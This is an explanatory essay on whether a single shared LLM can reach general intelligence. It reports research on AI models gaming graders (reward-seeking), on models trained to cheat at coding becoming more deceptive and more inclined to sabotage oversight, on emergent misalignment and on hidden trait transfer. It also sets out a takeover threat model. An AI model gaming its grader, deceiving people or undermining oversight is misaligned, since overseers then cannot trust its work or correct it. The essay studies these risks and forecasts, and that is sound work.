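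The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, so a developer couldn't use it to teach a skill while containing the side effects. Betley's control failed in this smaller model. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the security-course data.

Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased the general misbehaviour instead of diluting it. This result may matter more for a company with one shared engine, because the model takes in training data from many product teams. A small proportion of bad examples from each could add up to a problem that no single team would notice.

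Realistic mistakes seem to do less harm than the ones used in these experiments, however. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training on ordinary human-written data rarely caused broad misalignment, and the effect of mixed data depended on how much of it was wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. More worryingly, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, although they didn't become generally malicious.

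The damage is also easy to undo once somebody finds it. About 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, and examples unrelated to ethics could work too. With separate weights, a badly trained coding model couldn't corrupt an email assistant, even if nobody had found the damage. But if the coding model is a general LLM, it could still give its own users advice on robbing banks.

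### What varied practice rewards

Even if every example is sound, reinforcement learning can create a subtler fault that researchers call reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that. A reward-seeking model may produce the same work during training as a model that has become good at the task, but the two can behave differently when the grader is absent or easy to fool.

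On 3 December Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations published a mathematical framework for how such habits spread. The framework, which Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

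An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about the grader. In simplified form,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

where R₁ is the average reward for attempts with this reasoning and R₀ the average without it. The habit spreads as long as it pays better.

Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 attempts. If all of them are on one task, the model has 10,000 chances to master tricks that work there, so R₀ catches up with R₁ and the habit of thinking about the grader stops spreading. If they are split evenly across 100 different tasks, the model gets only 100 attempts at each, and its task-specific tricks stay weak. But thinking about the grader is useful in all 100 tasks, and practice on one improves it for the others, so R₁ can stay ahead long enough for the habit to take over.

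This depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as the special tricks do. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two types, which its author admits is unrealistic. The same pressure also favours useful general skills. One reader pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, carries over well too. Amodei favours training models in many environments because he expects breadth to produce general skills. If the framework is right, the same breadth can also encourage a general habit of pleasing the grader, which is a difficulty for the one-model bet.

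Evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then tested which it would follow. Later versions followed the grader more often. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published on 4 December, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model. The difference might come from the amount or variety of training, but neither study was designed to settle that.

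### The same mistake twice

A shared engine also makes its errors harder to catch. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 5 per cent of invoices, and a second agent checks them and misses 5 per cent of the mistakes. The share of invoices that go out wrong is 0.25 per cent. But if the checker runs on the same weights, it may misread an invoice for the same reason as the first agent. If it misses half the mistakes, the share rises tenfold to 2.5 per cent.

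A checker from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

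Models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, also in 2025, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Such similarity could matter more when millions of job applicants or investors ask for advice. Using separate specialised models might not solve this if their developers train them on the same web pages or on answers from the same large models.

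Checks that don't rely on a language model avoid the problem, but they can't cover judgements such as whether a dinner was a business expense.

### Families, routers and coding models

The leading companies each run several closely related models, such as OpenAI's Astra and Sol or Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which differ mainly in price and ability. Neither company has divided its main range into separate models for law, accounting and physics.

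A router is a program that chooses which model answers a request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT's router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned first. If 80 per cent of requests can go to a model that costs a tenth as much, the total cost falls by 72 per cent. But if the router sends a quarter of the hard requests to the cheaper model, 5 per cent of all requests get a worse answer than they should. The router failed for part of launch day, and Altman said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped routing free users' requests automatically.

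Companies have been less consistent about separate coding models. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for software work, in September 2025. A year later, GPT-6 Astra was running both Codex and the chatbot. Cognition released its own fast coding model, SWE-1.5, in October 2025, built on an openly available base, but it also uses Astra in its agent, Devin. Speed is a good reason to keep a specialised model, even if it knows no more about programming than the general one.

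Alibaba and DeepSeek disagree about whether reasoning needs separate weights. In July 2025 Alibaba stopped combining quick answers and long reasoning in one Qwen3 model, saying that training two would give better quality. A month later DeepSeek combined them in V3.1. Both companies had commercial reasons to get this right, so any loss of quality from interference between the two modes was probably small enough for other design choices to outweigh it.

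None of this amounts to a separate brain for each line of work, so for the purposes of the bet it is still one engine. Models built on the same base can also pass faults to one another. In another 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the lists never mentioned owls. The trait generally did not pass between models built on different bases. A company that wants an independent check therefore needs a model built on a different base, not just a product with a different name.

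### Whether separate parts are safer

*Towards AGI via Specialized Intelligence* compares LLMs to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Earlier machines had physical switches that cut off the beam if something was wrong. The Therac-25's designers removed them and relied on software both to control the beam and to keep it safe. The essay argues that an LLM asked to check its own behaviour has the same weakness, and proposes separate modules whose inputs and outputs engineers can inspect.

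Independent checks do matter, but they don't require a modular brain. A company can put a separate check around an LLM, as OpenAI does when a Dot is about to take an action that affects an account. Separate modules also aren't necessarily readable. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost would be easy to inspect if a designer wrote it as a short rule. But a JEPA passes on its world model's predictions as lists of numbers, and nobody can find a plan to deceive in those numbers without special tools.

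An LLM at least does some of its reasoning in words. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad advice, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. By measuring the toxic persona inside the network, they could also sometimes detect a problem before ordinary test questions did. Either method could miss a model that has learned to hide its aims, but engineers would have to invent equivalents for a system that never used language.

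Adam Marblestone, the head of Convergent Research and a former DeepMind scientist, makes a different case for LLMs. He told Transformer that a model trained on a huge sample of human writing starts with something close to ordinary human values, which developers can adjust to make it honest and helpful. A system that learns only by trial and error has no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Marblestone thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by selling models trained on human text before anyone built a powerful trial-and-error learner.

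A specialised system that only steers a boat can do limited harm. He is worried about general trial-and-error learners, such as the one Silver wants to build without having it imitate people. A person reading a rule that rewards a user's heart rate, sleep and exercise knows that it doesn't permit forcing her onto a treadmill. Designers would have to think of that limit themselves and teach it to a system that has learned nothing from people.

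Emergent misalignment complicates Marblestone's argument, because a model learns both ordinary values and how to write as a villain from the same human text. Still, the ordinary character seems to be the default, since it took 6,000 bad examples to change the original GPT-4o and only about 200 good ones to bring it back. His argument also applies best to a model fresh from pre-training. As developers add more reinforcement learning, their models spend more of their training earning points from a grader that can only approximate what people want, like the agents in the boat race.

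## What the dispute means for forecasts

LeCun considers LLMs a dead end, but he doesn't quite conclude that human-level AI is far off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as writing in October 2024 that it "will take several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. A decade from then is 2034, only a few years after the dates that many believers in LLMs give. The forecast depends less on whether LLMs lack something than on how long it will take to find and use what is missing.

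### How long a breakthrough takes

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, Scott Alexander estimates the wait from nothing but the dates of earlier breakthroughs. He relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The reasoning is that, without other information, today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. Suppose T years have passed since the last one, and these make up a fraction u of the whole gap. The gap is then T/u years long, and the remaining wait is longer than t only if u is less than T/(T + t). Since every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely,

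$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

This is a half when t equals T, and three-quarters when t is a third of T. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017, so T is 9. The rule therefore gives an even chance of an equally big advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is 16, so the rule gives an even chance within 16 years and a one-in-four chance within a little over five.

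He works out only those two cases, but his list of landmarks includes others.

| If the missing idea is as big as | T | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within | One-in-ten chance of waiting more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
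| The multi-layer network, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

Alexander argues against people who say that AI needs a new paradigm and so isn't worth worrying about yet. On his figures, they should still give a 25 per cent chance that the new paradigm arrives within three to five years. This is a reason to doubt confident claims that it is far off, but it doesn't support expecting it soon, since the same rule gives a one-in-ten chance that the next advance comparable to the transformer is more than 81 years away.

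The rule is crude, as his own list shows. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer network, it would have given an even chance of another landmark within nine years, the same forecast it gives today, nine years after the transformer. The next landmark took another 34 years. The rule allowed a 21 per cent chance of a wait that long, so this doesn't refute it, but anyone who had planned around the median would have been 25 years out. The forecast also moves later the longer nothing turns up. The median date for the next landmark is now 2035, but if none has appeared by 2030, it will be 2043. Sarma and colleagues mention that human forecasters have similarly tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, though the data on this are thin.

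The choice of T is also open. Alexander reads LeCun as accepting deep learning but not LLMs, which suggests a T of 9, and Marcus as wanting to combine deep learning with something else, which is closer to 16. But nobody can measure the size of an idea before finding it, and AI may need more than one. LeCun told Manyika that a few were missing. If AI needs two independent advances, each with a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three years, the chance of having both by then is about 6 per cent. This possibility seems to deserve more attention than Alexander gives it, because it cuts the short-term odds sharply.

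He does consider whether the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that growing fields usually make up for this by adding researchers, that AI research has grown unusually fast, and that AI systems will increasingly help. He therefore treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait. Sarma and colleagues describe an opposing view, that current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them. The autumn's mathematical results weaken that view, since one proof introduced a completely new construction. In Epoch AI's research tasks, however, the models mostly reused existing ideas, and designing a new kind of AI is probably more like those tasks than like writing a proof that software can check.

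A new approach may also need its own years of scaling. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. If the next idea takes as long to mature, the one-in-four date moves from 2029 to 2034. Alexander expects a much shorter delay, because companies spent most of those five years building up the computing power they now have. He is probably right about the chips, but training data could still cause a delay, because a system that learns from robots or head-mounted cameras needs recordings that hardly exist yet. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader cites an argument that developers can't convert a model trained by imitation into one that learns continually and would have to train it differently from the start. Another reader suspects that the obstacle to continual learning is mostly economic, since each customer's copy would have to start learning again whenever the company upgraded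 the main model.

Alexander's last argument is that companies won't seriously pursue a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing ideas, and then progress at the old rate. LeCun agrees that companies are reluctant to change course. In July he described Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", too afraid of falling behind to leave LLMs, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). But Alexander's estimate of a few months is a guess, and it depends on one of the existing ideas working. LeCun published his design in 2022, and the robots built on it still fail at simple jobs.

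### What researchers believe

The survey that critics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The Decoder (2025) reports that 475 people answered it, 67 per cent of them from academia and 53 per cent from North America, and that it accompanied the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025. Of the respondents, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). More than 60 per cent thought, like Marcus, that AI would need symbolic parts.

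Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76 per cent as a judgement on scaling up LLMs, but the question covered current approaches more broadly, including the reinforcement learning that Silver favours and arguably LeCun's JEPA. "Dead end" also overstates the result. Respondents who thought that LLMs needed one more good idea could have chosen "unlikely", even if they expected that idea within two years, because the question had no date.

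The number of people who answered the AGI questions is also uncertain. The survey covered 17 topics (Smith, 2025), and respondents chose which ones to answer. According to AAAI (2025), only 31 per cent, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76 per cent figure is based on far fewer than 475 people, probably those most interested in the subject. Respondents also answered when reasoning models were new and METR's longest time horizon was no more than about an hour.

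In a later survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel put the chance at about 81 per cent or higher and another quarter at about 30 per cent or lower. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven, and the proof came a year after the institute published these answers. One event can't show which experts are better forecasters in general, but the experts in the lower quarter should be surprised that it happened at all, and that it happened 14 years before 2040.

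Surveys that ask for dates have moved the same way. In 2022 the median researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, but the date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to the time businesses need to adopt a technology and partly to the wording of the questions. The gap is larger than most of the differences between believers in LLMs and their critics. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses a less demanding definition of AGI, the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

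### What divides the forecasters

In a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models, Sarma and colleagues call the sufficiency of current methods "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. They divide it into whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence. Newport denies that the gains will continue, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly against him. LeCun argues that they won't add up to general intelligence, so he can accept higher test scores and still hold his view.

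In their account, people who think current designs need only small improvements expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think it needs targeted new ideas expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning itself has reached its limits expect it in the 2050s or later. Alexander's medians, 2035 and 2042, both fall in the second group's range, but the dates by which he gives AGI a one-in-four chance, 2029 and 2031, fall in the first group's. A forecaster's central date is therefore a poor guide to how seriously she should take the next five years.

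Another group accepts that AGI may come soon but doubts it will change the economy before the 2040s, because regulation, robotics and the reorganisation of firms all take time. They could agree with Amodei about the models and with LeCun about most people's jobs.

### Predictions with dates

LeCun's prediction that LLMs will be largely obsolete within five years dates from the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025. In the forum's transcript, *Debating Technology*, he expects a new kind of AI architecture to emerge "within the next three to five years". AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) reports his stronger claim that "nobody in their right mind" would then use today's systems, at least as the central component. His prediction could still be right if LLMs are used as the language module of a larger system.

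By April 2026 he sounded more cautious. Brown University quotes him as saying that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI, without having reached it. The two predictions differ, since an architecture can appear well before anyone is convinced of where it leads. But the five-year window now ends in 2031 instead of 2030, and he promises less by the end of it.

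LeCun's claim about early 2027 comes from an interview of 15 May. According to the podcast's own description, in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by then. Video Highlight's summary of the interview links the date to companies that want robots and other practical systems. That is a much weaker claim, because many of those companies already look beyond LLMs. According to the same summary, LeCun expects demonstrations in robotics, industrial control and healthcare within 12 to 18 months. The large AI companies show no sign of changing their minds. LeCun called the industry "completely LLM-pilled" in January (Fortune, 2026), and in October he still told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough would not come from LLMs (凤凰网).

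Newport's forecasts assume LeCun is right. According to Summify's *Are LLMs a Dead-End?*, Newport expects developers to spend one to three years building many useful applications on existing LLMs, without mass automation of jobs. Customers would turn to smaller and cheaper models, and the largest providers could crash. Reliable modular systems for particular fields would follow in three to ten years. He thought early signs would appear within a year, which means by March.

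Marcus made his most testable predictions in 2022, when he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on them. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

The optimists have been bolder with dates. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Fortune (2025) quotes his view that AGI "could come as early as 2026", but because of the word "could", no outcome can contradict this forecast. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, telling the American government that powerful AI systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In January 2026 Amodei expected models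 at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Capacity reports his estimate that AI could affect as many as half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years. LeCun rejects that estimate.

| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a new architecture displaces LLMs as the core | 2028 to 2030 | Open, but the leading companies still build on LLMs |
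| LeCun: the industry recognises the shift | Early 2027 | Very unlikely for the large AI companies |
| LeCun: demonstrations in robotics, industry and healthcare | May to November 2027 | Open |
| Newport: large LLM providers crash | 2027 to 2029 | Open; chip shares fell, but Anthropic's share sale set a record |
| Newport: modular systems rival people in their fields | 2029 to 2036 | Too early to judge |
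| Marcus: no AI cook for any kitchen | 2029 | Holding |
| Marcus: no conversion of arbitrary proofs | 2029 | Close to failing, three years early |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90 per cent of code | September 2025 | Missed across the industry |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Mathematics qualifies, ordinary office work doesn't |
| Amodei: half of entry-level jobs affected | 2026 to 2030 | Open, and "affected" is vague |

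Critics and cautious experts have made their clearest errors by underestimating progress on work that a computer can check, especially mathematics, while optimists have made theirs by expecting success on such work to spread quickly to everything else.

### Christiano's three years

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A month earlier, LeCun had said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

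LeCun and Christiano disagree less about today's models than it may seem. LeCun thinks LLMs are intrinsically unsafe because they can't predict the consequences of their actions, and he concludes that people should build something else. Christiano sees the danger in what companies are already building, and some of the evidence on reward-seeking supports his account of how training can go wrong.

The main disagreement is over which abilities matter. LeCun compares machines with cats and small children and finds the machines helpless in the physical world. But a system might not need a cat's abilities to cause a catastrophe through computer networks. It would need to be very good at software, and LeCun grants that LLMs excel at software and mathematics. AI research consists largely of those two fields. If LLMs can speed up that research, they could help find whatever they lack. According to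 Video Highlight's summary of his May interview, LeCun answers that LLMs solve problems well but lack the creativity for higher-level work such as designing software or forming new concepts.

Moderate disagreements can also multiply into large ones. A takeover within three years requires AI that is capable enough, has aims its developers didn't intend, and gets past their safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person puts these chances at 50, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions are met. That makes the chance of a takeover 15 per cent, which most people would call a high risk of losing control of the world. Another person who says 5, 20 and 20 per cent arrives at 0.2 per cent, 75 times lower, and can reasonably say he isn't worried.

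Better data would help, but the most useful figures, on how much AI now speeds up AI research, are inside the AI companies. Their employees' impressions are a poor substitute. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Discussion doesn't reliably resolve the disagreement either. In one forecasting tournament, specialists and people with excellent records of forecasting short-term questions debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end.
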